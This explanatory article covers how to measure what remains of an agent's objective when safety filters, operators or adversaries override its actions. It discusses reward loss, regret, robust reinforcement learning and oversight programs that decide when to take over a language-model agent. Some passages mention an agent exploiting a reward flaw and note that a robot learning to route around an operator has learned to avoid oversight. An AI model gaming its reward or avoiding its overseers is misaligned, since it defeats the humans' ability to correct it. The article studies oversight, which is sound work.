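# Measuring whether an agent's original objectives survive when another controller overrides its behaviour

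## What is being measured when one controller overrides another?

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a delivery robot, a program that flies a drone, or a person playing chess. A second controller can often change what the agent does. For example, a safety filter might block a dangerous manoeuvre, an operator might take the joystick, a researcher might alter the agent's neural network while it runs, or an attacker might plant text that a language model follows as an instruction. People can try to measure how much of the agent's original objective survives, but the result depends on what they count as the objective and what they count as survival.

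Delivery robots are an everyday example of overriding. PhillyVoice's *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks* (2026) describes carts in Philadelphia that can call a remote supervisor when they get into trouble, and the supervisor then takes the cart to a secure location. A customer waiting for dinner would call that a failure, but the owner of a cart worth roughly $10,000 probably would not. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco Robotics' new model drives itself, whereas remote human operators used to do more of the driving. A person or a program can therefore fill either role in an override. The original agent is the one that would act if nobody interfered, and the overriding controller is whatever replaces, corrects or steers its actions.

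### States, actions, policies and rewards

The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, the state could be its location and whether it still has the parcel. An action, a, is something the robot can do in that state, such as move to the next square. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

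After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that a function R fixes in advance. Suppose the delivery robot earns +10 when it hands over the parcel and −1 for every step it takes, so that dawdling costs something. The return is the total reward over a run. Since chance can make two runs of the same policy come out differently, the quantity to compare is the expected return, J(π). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give the general form, where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps:

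J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For tasks that end after a limited number of steps, one can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards without discounting. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) does this for chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

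In an ordinary MDP, whatever the policy picks is what happens. Langlois and Everitt dropped that assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) keeps every part of the MDP and adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. The rule that describes the executed actions is then

π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

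Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and π̇ the empirical policy. Plainer names are "original policy" and "executed policy". The two policies are equal when nothing overrides the agent. When another controller does override it, the expected return is J(π̇), computed with the same reward function R, and the reward loss is J(π) − J(π̇).

P_A takes the agent's whole policy as input, not just the action it proposed. Langlois and Everitt built a small test environment that shows why this matters. A supervisor runs the agent's policy in a simulator before letting the agent work on a real task. If the simulated agent exploits a flaw in its reward, the supervisor changes the agent's real action to "abort". The action taken in the real state therefore depends on what the policy does in the simulator.

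Some overrides ignore the original policy altogether. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy intervention as one that overwrites the natural policy and is "oblivious" to how the agent was behaving before. In a MAMDP, this is the limiting case in which P_A is the same for every π. The executed policy then keeps nothing of the original, so if the objective is still served, that is due to the overriding controller or to luck.

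In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) apply the MAMDP to drones that a pilot or an automatic safety system can take over in flight. Because a drone sees only part of its surroundings, they let the override depend on the history of the flight as well as the current state. At each step they record the action the policy proposed, the action the aircraft carried out, and a label m that is 0 when the policy is in control and k when supervisor number k is. This log makes it easy to calculate the override rate, which is the share of steps at which the two actions differ.

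### Forms of override

The simplest override, replacement, discards the agent's action and substitutes another. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe a system that allows the proposed action if a safety check can verify it. Otherwise, the system substitutes either a randomly chosen verified action or the command of a failsafe controller. The check never passes an unsafe action, but it can reject a safe one. Some replacements will therefore prevent no harm, and a measure that assumes they all do will overstate the benefit of the safety check.

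Replacement also works on people. In the chess study by Narayanan and colleagues, the original agent is a human player with policy π_H. A gating function φ(s) gives the probability that an AI overrides the player in position s, and an override policy π_I picks the substitute move. The executed policy is a mixture of the two:

π̇(a | s) = (1 − φ(s)) π_H(a | s) + φ(s) π_I(a | s)

A budget caps the expected share of moves at which the AI may step in. The override rate can be lower than that share, because the AI might choose the move the player was about to make.

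A gentler filter replaces the agent's proposed action with the nearest one that passes the safety check, which Krasowski and colleagues call action projection. If the agent proposes turning a drone 40 degrees and at most 25 degrees is safe, the drone turns 25. Projection suits steering angles but is awkward for moves on a grid, where there may be no sensible way to decide whether "left" or "wait" is closer to "forward". A small correction can still have a large effect if it comes just before a fork in the route.

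When the policy is a set of probabilities, a constraint can instead remove the forbidden actions and rescale the rest. Langlois and Everitt's formula divides the probability of each allowed action by the sum of the allowed probabilities. Suppose a robot goes left with probability 0.5, straight on with 0.3 and right with 0.2. If "right" is forbidden, it goes left with probability 0.625 and straight on with 0.375, so its relative preference between those two actions is unchanged.

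Blending mixes the two controllers' commands. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the executed action as (1 − λ) times the agent's own action plus λ times a safe action, where the weight λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the situation gets riskier. The agent keeps some influence until λ reaches 1, but blending can still serve the original objective worse than replacement does. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, let people use a gamepad to correct a robot arm that was following a language instruction. In simulation, the arm succeeded 8.3% of the time on its own, 65.5% when the person's command fully replaced the robot's, and 44.0% when the system averaged the two. On a real arm, the gap between takeover and averaging was smaller, 77.4% against 64.3%. To explain why averaging did not lighten people's workload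 in simulation, Zhou and colleagues point to one task that needed sustained motion opposite to the policy's own; equal and opposite commands cancel when averaged.

The roles can also be reversed in blended control, with the person as the original agent. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), a person drives and the robot adds its own command, with a weight that grows as the robot becomes more confident about what the person wants. The designers capped the weight at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control.

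Other overrides change the process that produces the action instead of replacing the action directly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from a box-pushing puzzle whose levels contain a short route and a long one. At every time step, the researchers added a pattern of activity to the agent's recurrent memory at the positions along the short route. In this network, the pattern represents a square the agent will never step on. With this kind of override, the network outputs only the altered action, so there is no separate proposal to log.

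New instructions act through the agent's input. Zhou and colleagues mention a robot model that accepts verbal coaching while it works, so someone who sees the arm reach for the wrong cup can correct it aloud. The coaching doesn't change the network's weights or filter its output, so in one sense every action is still the agent's own. For a meaningful comparison, "original policy" has to refer to the policy under the original instruction. Hostile text also enters the system through the input.

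### What counts as the original objective

The training reward, R, is the most convenient candidate because it is already a number. In Conrad and colleagues' work, a drone earns 50 for reaching the destination and loses 30 for a collision and 0.05 per time step, with further terms for progress, distance from other aircraft and smooth steering. The simulator computes R from the actions the aircraft carried out, so it can score a flight whether the policy or a supervisor was steering. R's weakness is that it is written by hand, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that such a reward can leave out details, and that an agent can then learn unsafe behaviour that scores well.

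Many current systems are also given an instruction, which can matter more than any reward from their training. The robot arm in the *SAPS* experiments receives a sentence of text describing a task, and it succeeds if it completes that task. One failure the human corrections were meant to fix was the arm doing the wrong task. A policy that can do many tasks well still fails by this standard if it does the wrong one.

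When no reward or instruction is available, or nobody trusts that the agent learned the intended goal, evaluators have to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse has a 75% chance of reaching the side it chooses and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 10%, those odds reverse, and a mouse that was after cheese will switch to going left once it has had enough trials to notice the change. A mouse that keeps going right was after something else or was not choosing at all.

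The test is harder to apply to a trained robot. The policy is usually frozen once training ends and no longer adapts, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished policy. An observer can still guess a frozen policy's goal from its behaviour across many situations. Some overrides depend on a similar guess about a person's goal. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes blended control in which the robot keeps a list of goals the user might have, picks the most likely one and computes its own command from it. If it picks the wrong goal, it pulls the user towards something they never wanted.

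The designer's intention underlies all of these. It is what the people responsible wanted, which R may specify poorly. Langlois and Everitt deliberately built this gap into their test environment. In the real task, completing the job earns 2, exploiting the flaw in the reward earns 3, and aborting earns −3. When the supervisor aborts an agent that was about to exploit the flaw, the agent's reward for that step drops from 3 to −3, but the designers would call the intervention good. An override is a useful redirection if, judged by the designer's intention, the outcome is better than it would have been without the override, and a harmful divergence if the outcome is worse. The reward loss alone can't distinguish the two.

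### What can survive

Even when the agent's objective is settled, an override can affect the outcome and the agent's behaviour differently. For a delivery agent, the outcome survives if the parcel arrives, whatever the route. The behaviour survives if the executed actions stay close to what the original policy would have done, and the distance between the two is the behavioural drift. A small drift can still ruin the outcome. For example, replacing one of a chess player's forty moves changes little of the player's behaviour but may lose the game.

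Another thing to measure is the agent's disposition to pursue its goal once released, which a record of the override may not show. The drones of Conrad and colleagues keep a running memory of the flight, which continues to update while a supervisor steers. The researchers took the memory from an interrupted flight at the moment of release and put it into a matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the aircraft's position and current observation unchanged. Collisions after that point rose by 4.6%. The increase could reflect a loss of competence more than of purpose, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. An agent that keeps learning during overrides may also have a different policy afterwards.

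### The delivery robot

A small example shows how these quantities differ. The robot from earlier carries a parcel through a building. It earns +10 for a delivery and −1 per step, with no discounting. Without an override, it always takes the same route, which delivers in 4 steps and goes past a vase. The robot breaks the vase with probability 0.2. R has no term for the vase, although the designers would mind if it broke. Breaking it is a side effect, meaning a change in the world that matters to people but is not reflected in the reward.

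On the way, the robot reaches a junction, where any one of three overrides can replace the single action it takes. The robot then drives itself again from wherever it ends up.

| Run | Steps | Delivery | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's own route | 4 | Yes | Breaks with probability 0.2 |
| Detour | 6 | Yes | None on the way |
| Diversion | 4 | No | None on the way |
| Wide swing | 4 | Yes | Always breaks |

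The diversion leads the robot into a room from which it cannot make the delivery. The wide swing around the junction knocks over the vase every time. In all three cases, the robot takes its own route under the original policy π, and the executed policy π̇ differs from π in one state, the junction.

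## How much of the original reward does an override cost?

The delivery robot's reward loss under each override is J(π) − J(π̇). On its own route, the robot earns 10 for the parcel and loses 4 for its steps, so J(π) = 6. The detour returns 10 − 6 = 4, a loss of 2. The diversion takes 4 steps without a delivery and returns −4, a loss of 10. The wide swing breaks a vase, but R has no term for the vase, so the return is still 6 and the loss is 0.

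The loss can also be negative, since the original agent may be bad at its own task. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm's success rate rose by 57.2 percentage points when a person's command replaced its own, which is a loss of −57.2 points if success is the reward.

J is an average over runs, so it doesn't show how the loss is spread. If an operator imposes the detour on every run, every parcel arrives two steps late and the expected loss is 2. The expected loss is also 2 if the operator sends one run in five into the dead-end room and leaves the rest alone, but then one parcel in five never arrives.

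The robot example also gives J(π) directly. When nobody can run the agent alone, evaluators have to estimate J(π), which is a separate problem.

### Comparing losses across tasks

A loss of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. If the designers set the reward at 100 per delivery and the penalty at 10 per step, the robot would have no reason to drive differently, but the detour would reduce its total reward by 20 instead of 2.

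The same problem appears in published results. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) let an adversary nudge every action of simulated robots. Under the strongest attack, the return of HalfCheetah, a running robot trained with the standard algorithm TD3, fell from 9,745 to 2,941. The return of Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell from 3,155 to 621. HalfCheetah lost far more points but kept 30% of its return, compared with 20% for Hopper.

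Those percentages come from dividing by J(π), which removes the units but leaves the zero point arbitrary. Suppose the designers add a fixed bonus of 10 to every run. Nothing about the robot's choices changes, but the detour goes from 4 out of 6 (67%) to 14 out of 16 (88%). To fix this, one can subtract the return of some reference performance, the base, from both numbers:

retained share = (J(π̇) − J(base)) / (J(π) − J(base))

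The bonus now cancels in each difference, and the units cancel in the division. If the base is a robot that takes 4 steps and delivers nothing, J(base) = −4. The detour then retains (4 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.8, the diversion 0 and the wide swing 1.

The base is a choice, though, and it can change the answer a lot:

| Base | J(base) | Detour | Diversion | Wide swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four steps, no delivery | −4 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
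| Robot never sets off | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Ten steps, no delivery | −10 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1 |

The same diversion retains more than a third of the objective or a negative share of it, depending on the row. I don't think any of these rows is wrong.

The natural base is a parked robot if the alternative to an overridden robot is no robot, or a robot that tries and fails if someone has already decided to send one. A very low base makes every override look better, because the share approaches 1 as J(base) falls. A base close to J(π) makes the share unstable. For example, if the base is a rival robot that always delivers in 5 steps and earns 5, the detour's share is −1. Evaluators can guard against these distortions by fixing the base before they see the results and reporting the raw returns beside the share.

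Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take the worst case as their base. They limit an attacker so that a chosen share α of the gap between the undisturbed return and the worst-case return stays within the agent's reach. If Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after action a in state s, their condition is

Q*(attack) ≥ Q*(worst) + α × (Q*(undisturbed) − Q*(worst))

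Subtracting Q*(worst) from both sides and dividing by the gap gives "retained share ≥ α". Schott and colleagues impose the condition at every state and action instead of once per run, because a disturbance that is harmless on open ground can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. Their base, the worst case, still depends on which attacks they allow. Allowing stronger attacks lowers the base and raises the share that the same disturbed run retains.

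### Charging the loss to single overrides

If a supervisor steps in forty times during a flight and the return drops by 30, the total doesn't show which interventions caused the drop. The performance difference lemma breaks that total down. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it to compare a learning program's old policy with its updated one, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists their paper among the first to state it. The lemma holds for any two policies, so it applies to π and π̇.

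It needs three definitions. V_π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the original policy π is in control. Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the next action is a and π takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

An advantage of −3 means that taking action a now, instead of leaving the choice to π, costs 3.

Now let a run unfold under the executed policy π̇, passing through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted rewards add up to J(π̇) on average. To that sum, at each step t, add γᵗ⁺¹V_π(sₜ₊₁) and subtract γᵗV_π(sₜ). Every state after the start then has its value added once, at the step that leads into it, and subtracted once, at the step that leads out of it. These terms cancel. All that remains is −V_π(s₀), which averages −J(π). So

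J(π̇) − J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (Rₜ + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ))]

The expected value of Rₜ + γV_π(sₜ₊₁), given the state and the action, is exactly Q_π(sₜ, aₜ). The bracket is therefore the advantage on average, and

J(π̇) − J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ)]

The reward loss is this sum with its sign reversed. For an endless run, the proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) stops the sum after m steps, which leaves the term γᵐ⁺¹V_π(sₘ₊₁). This term goes to zero as m grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) contains a version for runs of fixed length without discounting, which suits the delivery robot. In that version, the leftover term is zero because no reward follows the end of the run.

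Only the overridden steps contribute to the sum. When the original agent acts for itself, its action has an advantage of exactly zero if π always picks the same action in that state, and the advantages of its actions average zero if π chooses at random.

For the robot, that means the junction, which it reaches after k steps. Those steps no longer count, so V_π is 6 + k. Q_π is 4 + k for the action that starts the detour, −4 + k for the diversion and 6 + k for the wide swing. Subtracting V_π cancels the k and gives advantages of −2, −10 and 0, which match the losses for the whole run.

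When a run contains two overrides, their losses add up. Suppose the operator first imposes the detour and later strands the robot, so that it finishes its 6 steps without delivering. The return is −6, a loss of 12. The detour accounts for 2 of that and the stranding for the other 10, because without the stranding the return would have been 4.

This calculation assumes that π resumes control after every override, so it can give odd values to the individual overrides in a planned sequence. Suppose a chess player has a 0.5 chance of winning. An AI overrides one move with a queen sacrifice that the player wouldn't know how to follow up, and the player's chance drops to 0.1. On the next move, the AI overrides again with the right continuation, and the chance rises to 0.9. Under the lemma, the sacrifice is a loss of 0.4 and the continuation is a gain of 0.8. The total gain of 0.4 is correct, but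 anyone who used the individual values to decide which overrides to forbid would ban the sacrifice and so prevent the whole combination.

### A bound for random overrides

The lemma also limits how much an override can cost when all one knows is how often it happens. Suppose that at every step, whatever the agent proposes, another controller replaces the action with probability ε. The agent's own actions contribute zero on average. A replaced action costs at most max|A|, the largest advantage in absolute size, so the expected cost per step is at most ε·max|A|. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Hence

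reward loss ≤ ε · max|A| / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and max|A| = 1, the loss is at most 0.05 × 1 × 100 = 5. An agent that earns 1 per step has a discounted return of 100, so it loses at most 5% of its return.

This holds only if the timing is random. A controller that replaces 5% of the actions in a run of 1,000 steps could make all fifty replacements at the start, where discounting gives each step the most weight, and the loss could then reach 39.5.

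The bound is also weak where mistakes are permanent. If any replaced action permanently breaks the agent that earns 1 per step, a single override can reduce its total reward by 100. The formula then allows a loss of 500, five times everything the agent could earn, while the lemma's exact sum gives 84. The bound is higher because it counts further losses from overriding an agent that is already broken.

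Kakade and Langford have a sharper result for rare overrides. They studied a policy that follows π most of the time and some other policy π′ with a small probability. They meant it as a cautious way to update a policy, but a controller that seizes control at random produces the same mixture. Let c be the average cost of the replacement actions in the states that the original agent visits by itself, and let M be the largest average gain or cost of the replacement in any state. With the signs reversed, Kakade and Langford's theorem becomes

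reward loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (c + 2εγM / (1 − γ(1 − ε)))

For ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, c = 0.1 and M = 1, this gives a bound of 0.028, compared with 0.1 from the simpler formula. For ε = 0.05 it gives 8.8, and the simpler formula gives a tighter bound of 5. So when overrides are rare, evaluators can estimate much of the lost reward in familiar states. When overrides are frequent, the agent spends its time in states it would seldom have reached alone, and the reward lost by an action there may be quite different.

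These formulas can be misapplied because Kakade and Langford multiply every value by 1 − γ, which keeps values in the same range as a single reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no loss in those units can exceed 1, so a bound of 5 is useless. The figure of 5 above is in unscaled return.

### Loss and regret

Reward loss compares an overridden agent with the same agent acting without the override. Regret compares the overridden agent with the best that any policy could do under the same override. It equals J* − J(π̇), where J* is that best expected return.

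The two differ when the agent could have planned around the override. Suppose the building has a side corridor that avoids the junction and delivers in 5 steps, for a return of 5. The robot never uses it because its own route is quicker. If an operator now diverts every robot that reaches the junction, the best available policy takes the side corridor, and the robot's loss splits in two:

J(π) − J(π̇) = (J(π) − J*) + (J* − J(π̇))

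10 = 1 + 9

The override makes a loss of 1 unavoidable. The other 9 is regret, which the robot incurs by driving as if nothing had changed. If the original agent performed poorly, J* can exceed J(π), which makes the unavoidable loss negative.

Someone deciding whether to switch on a safety filter needs the loss, because the filter will interrupt the agent they already have, while someone deciding whether to retrain the agent needs the regret. A low regret isn't always good, though. A robot that takes the side corridor has learned to avoid the operator, and the designers would want to know that if the operator was there to stop it in an emergency.

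Action-robust reinforcement learning trains agents to do well under an override they expect. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) models this as a game between an agent and an adversary. In one version, the adversary chooses the action with probability α, and otherwise the agent does. In the other, every executed action blends both choices, with weight α on the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues compare the occasional takeover to a sudden push and the constant blend to a robot that is heavier than expected. In both versions, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return against the worst-case adversary, which therefore has zero regret under that adversary.

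The takeover game provably always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. In the blending game, the agent may have to randomise to do its best.

Schott and colleagues' condition on their attacks also falls on this side of the distinction. It applies to the return of a policy that has adapted to the attack, so an agent that has not adapted may keep less than α.

### Regret as a measure of overridden human rewards

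Stuart Armstrong has proposed using regret to describe an AI system overriding what a person wants. People don't come with a written R, so he models a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward, and p is a planner, a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and may do it badly. A pair is compatible with a person's behaviour if p applied to R produces that behaviour. Given a compatible pair, the degree to which the AI's action A overrides the person's reward is

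V*(R | A) − V_π(R | A)

V* is the reward the person would expect after A if they behaved ideally, and V_π is the reward they can expect from what they actually do.

In Armstrong's example, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses a feast if they aren't injected and more heroin if they are. Suppose their reward is enjoyment that people would generally endorse as genuine, with the feast worth 1/2 and the heroin worth 0. After the injection they get 0 when they could have had 1/2, so the regret is 1/2. Without the injection the regret is 0, so the measure matches intuition.

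But the same behaviour also fits another pair, in which the person is perfectly rational and the injection changes their reward to raw pleasure, worth 1 for heroin and 1/3 for the feast. They then choose the best option available, so the regret is 0. Armstrong accepts that observing the person can't settle which pair is right. His model describes what overriding would be but can't establish that it has happened.

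He also raises an objection to his own measure, which is that poor performance might show only that the person has limited rationality, or that the AI has reduced it, while the reward is intact. He replies that behaviour that serves R badly will serve some other reward better, so the AI is in effect making the person pursue that other reward. He acknowledges the awkward consequence that an AI counts as overriding people even if it does nothing while they pursue their goals imperfectly. A chess player who wins half their games, when ideal play would win nine in ten, has a regret of 0.4 before any AI gets involved.

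One repair is to subtract the regret the person would have had without the AI's action. If the action doesn't change V*, the difference equals the reward loss. In the heroin case both are 1/2. If the action does change V*, regret may not reflect the harm at all. Suppose the AI clears away the feast and leaves nothing the person would enjoy. The person does as well as possible with what remains, so their regret is zero, although the loss is still 1/2.

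Armstrong suggests addressing the objection more directly by testing whether the behaviour changes when the reward changes. An incompetent person given a new goal will do something different, if not very well, while a person whose reward no longer affects their behaviour will do the same thing whatever the goal. This is fairly easy to try with a robot, since one can enter a new address and see where it goes.

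### How return falls under an adversary

Tessler and colleagues tested their agents in simulation by replacing a growing share of the chosen actions with random noise. On most of the simulated robots, both kinds of robust training beat ordinary training, often even without noise. One exception was a pole-balancing task, where training against occasional takeovers made the agent perform worse than one trained the ordinary way. The researchers suggest that their settings, which they had tuned on another robot, may not have suited the task, or that a strong adversary prevents the agent from balancing the pole. The second explanation is consistent with what happens when mistakes are permanent, since replacing even a small share of actions can then lose the agent most of its return.

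Robustness to one kind of interference may not carry over to another. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) fed simulated drones false satellite positions, a kind of attack not included in the agents' training. Under the fixed version of the attack, the best conventional robust agent completed only about 20–24% of its missions, fewer than an agent with no robust training. An agent trained with their method, which gradually strengthens disturbances to the agent's observations, completed about 99–100%.

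The adversary's choice of action can affect the agent's reward more than how often or how far it intervenes. Nie and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot called Ant. They limited the shift in each action to 0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1, and varied how the adversary chose the shifts. An agent trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, earned a return of 2,964 undisturbed, 2,429 under random shifts, and 1,876 under shifts of the maximum size in random directions. The return fell to 540 when the adversary chose the shift that looked worst assuming later actions would be undisturbed, and to −114 when it also planned for its own future attacks. An attack that looks mild if the agent then regains control can therefore be severe if the attack continues.

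Nie and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that plans ahead, and compared them with ordinary TD3 agents and with agents trained by Tessler and colleagues' methods. For HalfCheetah under the strongest attack, the results were as follows, with a base of zero for the retained share:

| Training | Undisturbed return | Return under attack | Loss | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
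| Ordinary TD3 | 9,745 | 2,941 | 6,804 | 0.30 |
| Tessler and colleagues' methods | 1,461 | 676 | 785 | 0.46 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 12,088 | 3,228 | 8,860 | 0.27 |

Nie and colleagues' agent earned the most reward both with and without the attack, although under attack its lead over ordinary TD3 was smaller than the standard error of either figure (about 420 each). It also lost the most reward under attack and kept the smallest share of what it had earned without it. The agent that lost the least and kept the largest share earned little even without the attack, and under attack it earned less than a quarter as much as ordinary TD3.

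## How can we know what the agent would have done without the override?

To compute a reward loss, J(π) − J(π̇), an evaluator needs the average return with the override and the average return without it. A log of overridden runs provides only the return with the override. When an operator sends the delivery robot on the detour, the log records a delivery in 6 steps, but not the 4 steps the robot would have taken on its own route.

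Comparing overridden runs with untouched runs is misleading if the overriding controller chooses when to intervene. Suppose boxes block the robot's own route one day in five, and on those days the robot would try for 10 steps and give up, for a return of −10. The operator sees the boxes and imposes the detour on exactly those days. Overridden runs then return 4 and untouched runs return 6, so the override seems to lower the return by 2. It actually raises the return by 14 each time, because without it the return on those days would have been −10. A good safety filter can easily look harmful in this comparison, since it acts mostly in bad situations.

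The right comparison is with the counterfactual run, which is what would have happened from the same situation without the override. How closely we can approximate it depends mainly on whether we can rerun the world from that situation.

### Paired runs

In a simulator, an evaluator can run the agent twice from the same start, once with the override and once without. The chance events come from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. If both runs use the same seed, the same chance events can occur in each.

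Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out how much this helps. Take n seeds, subtract the outcome without the change from the outcome with it on each seed, and average the differences. The variance of that average is

Var = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and ρ is their correlation across seeds. If the two sets of runs use unrelated seeds, the last term disappears. Pairing therefore helps when ρ is positive. If the two standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.9, paired runs are as precise as ten times as many unpaired ones.

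Suppose crowds add 4 steps to both of the delivery robot's routes on half of all days. Its own route then returns 6 on a quiet day and 2 on a crowded day, while the detour returns 4 and 0. If the evaluator compares the two routes on the same day, the difference is always 2, so a single pair of runs gives the exact loss. If the routes are run on unrelated days, the evaluator needs 200 runs of each to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.2.

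Pairing can also increase the variance. If one route is always empty when the other is crowded, the paired difference is 6 on some days and −2 on others, and its variance is twice what comparing unrelated days would give. Sharma notes the same reversal for negative correlations.

Sharma tested the method on a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income on 22 seeds. When the simulated government aimed for both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about 20 times as many runs to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

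Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee the same random events throughout a run. The detour takes two more steps than the robot's own route, so a program that draws one random number per step will soon use different numbers for the same events. A programmer can prevent this by giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers. Complex simulators have other sources of mismatch. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset of alternative driving manoeuvres, reruns routes in the simulator CARLA with the same scenario and seed, but other cars' paths, traffic light phases and sensor timing can still differ. An audit measures these differences and filters out poor matches, but according to the dataset's documentation, this cannot make the alternatives exact counterfactuals.

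### Branching from a saved state

If the simulator can save its complete state, the evaluator can save it just before the override and run each candidate action from that state. Every run then has the same history up to the override.

For the delivery robot, the evaluator would save the state at the junction and run the robot's own action and each of the three overrides from it, with the robot following π afterwards in every case. The expected returns of these branches are the Q_π values in the performance difference lemma, so branching directly measures how much a single override lowers the expected return. If events after the junction are partly random, each branch needs several runs.

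*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used branching to examine a common way of deciding when to override a language-model agent. An oversight program estimates the probability that the agent will fail and steps in when the estimate crosses a threshold. Zhang and colleagues argue that the probability of failure doesn't show whether stepping in would help. For example, two agents may both be 82% likely to fail, but a stronger agent could still complete one task and not the other.

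Their main experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based environment with household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. The original agents were two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers recorded runs, picked decision points, and replayed each run up to its decision point. They kept a replay only if it matched the original at every step. From each point they then ran three actions:

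- Continue: the original agent carries on to the end.
- Intervene: an expert planner built into the environment takes over and keeps control.
- Quit: the run stops.

Success scores 1, failure −1, and quitting 0. Each step subtracts 0.01, and the handover subtracts 0.05. The "continue" branch is the counterfactual run, and the difference in score between "intervene" and "continue" is the override's effect.

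Zhang and colleagues score an oversight program by its regret. If u_a(h) is the utility of action a at decision point h, and there are N decision points, then

regret = (1/N) Σ [max_a u_a(h) − u_chosen(h)]

For example, suppose the agent would fail after 10 more steps (−1.10), while the expert would succeed in 10 (0.85). Letting the agent continue has a regret of 1.95, and quitting has a regret of 0.85. This is narrower than regret against the best possible policy, because it compares only three actions at one moment.

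The researchers ran most branches only once, so a lucky run could make the wrong action look best. To check, they repeated "continue" and "intervene" five times from 72 decision points in ALFWorld and 72 in ScienceWorld, a similar environment with science tasks. Averaging the five runs changed the best action at 3 points in ALFWorld (4.2%) and 6 in ScienceWorld (8.3%), mostly where the options were nearly tied. The advantage of their method over failure-triggered oversight changed by only 0.001 in each environment. Picking the best of several single runs also inflates every regret figure, but the inflation cancels in comparisons of two programs on the same branches.

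### Does predicting failure tell an overseer when to intervene?

The most informative experiment in *Calibration Is Not Control* changed only what the oversight program learned to predict. The program received the same 26 features of the run so far and used the same type of statistical model throughout, and it used the same kind of threshold rule in every row below except the last. The second column of results comes from a separate set of runs, with decision points spread evenly from start to finish.

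| What the program learned to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, points spread over the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Utility of intervening minus utility of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of intervening | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both utilities separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

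Programs that learned about the expert did much better than those that learned only about the original agent. The difference between the two utilities was a slightly worse guide than only the utility of intervening, because you can't tell from the difference when both options are worse than quitting.

A forecast of failure is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases it puts at 70% do fail. Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities, but if it keeps the cases in the same order, a threshold can still separate only the same groups as before. Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration, cut the calibration error of the agents' self-reported confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. Among decision points with a predicted failure probability above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two groups were mixed together along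 the probability scale.

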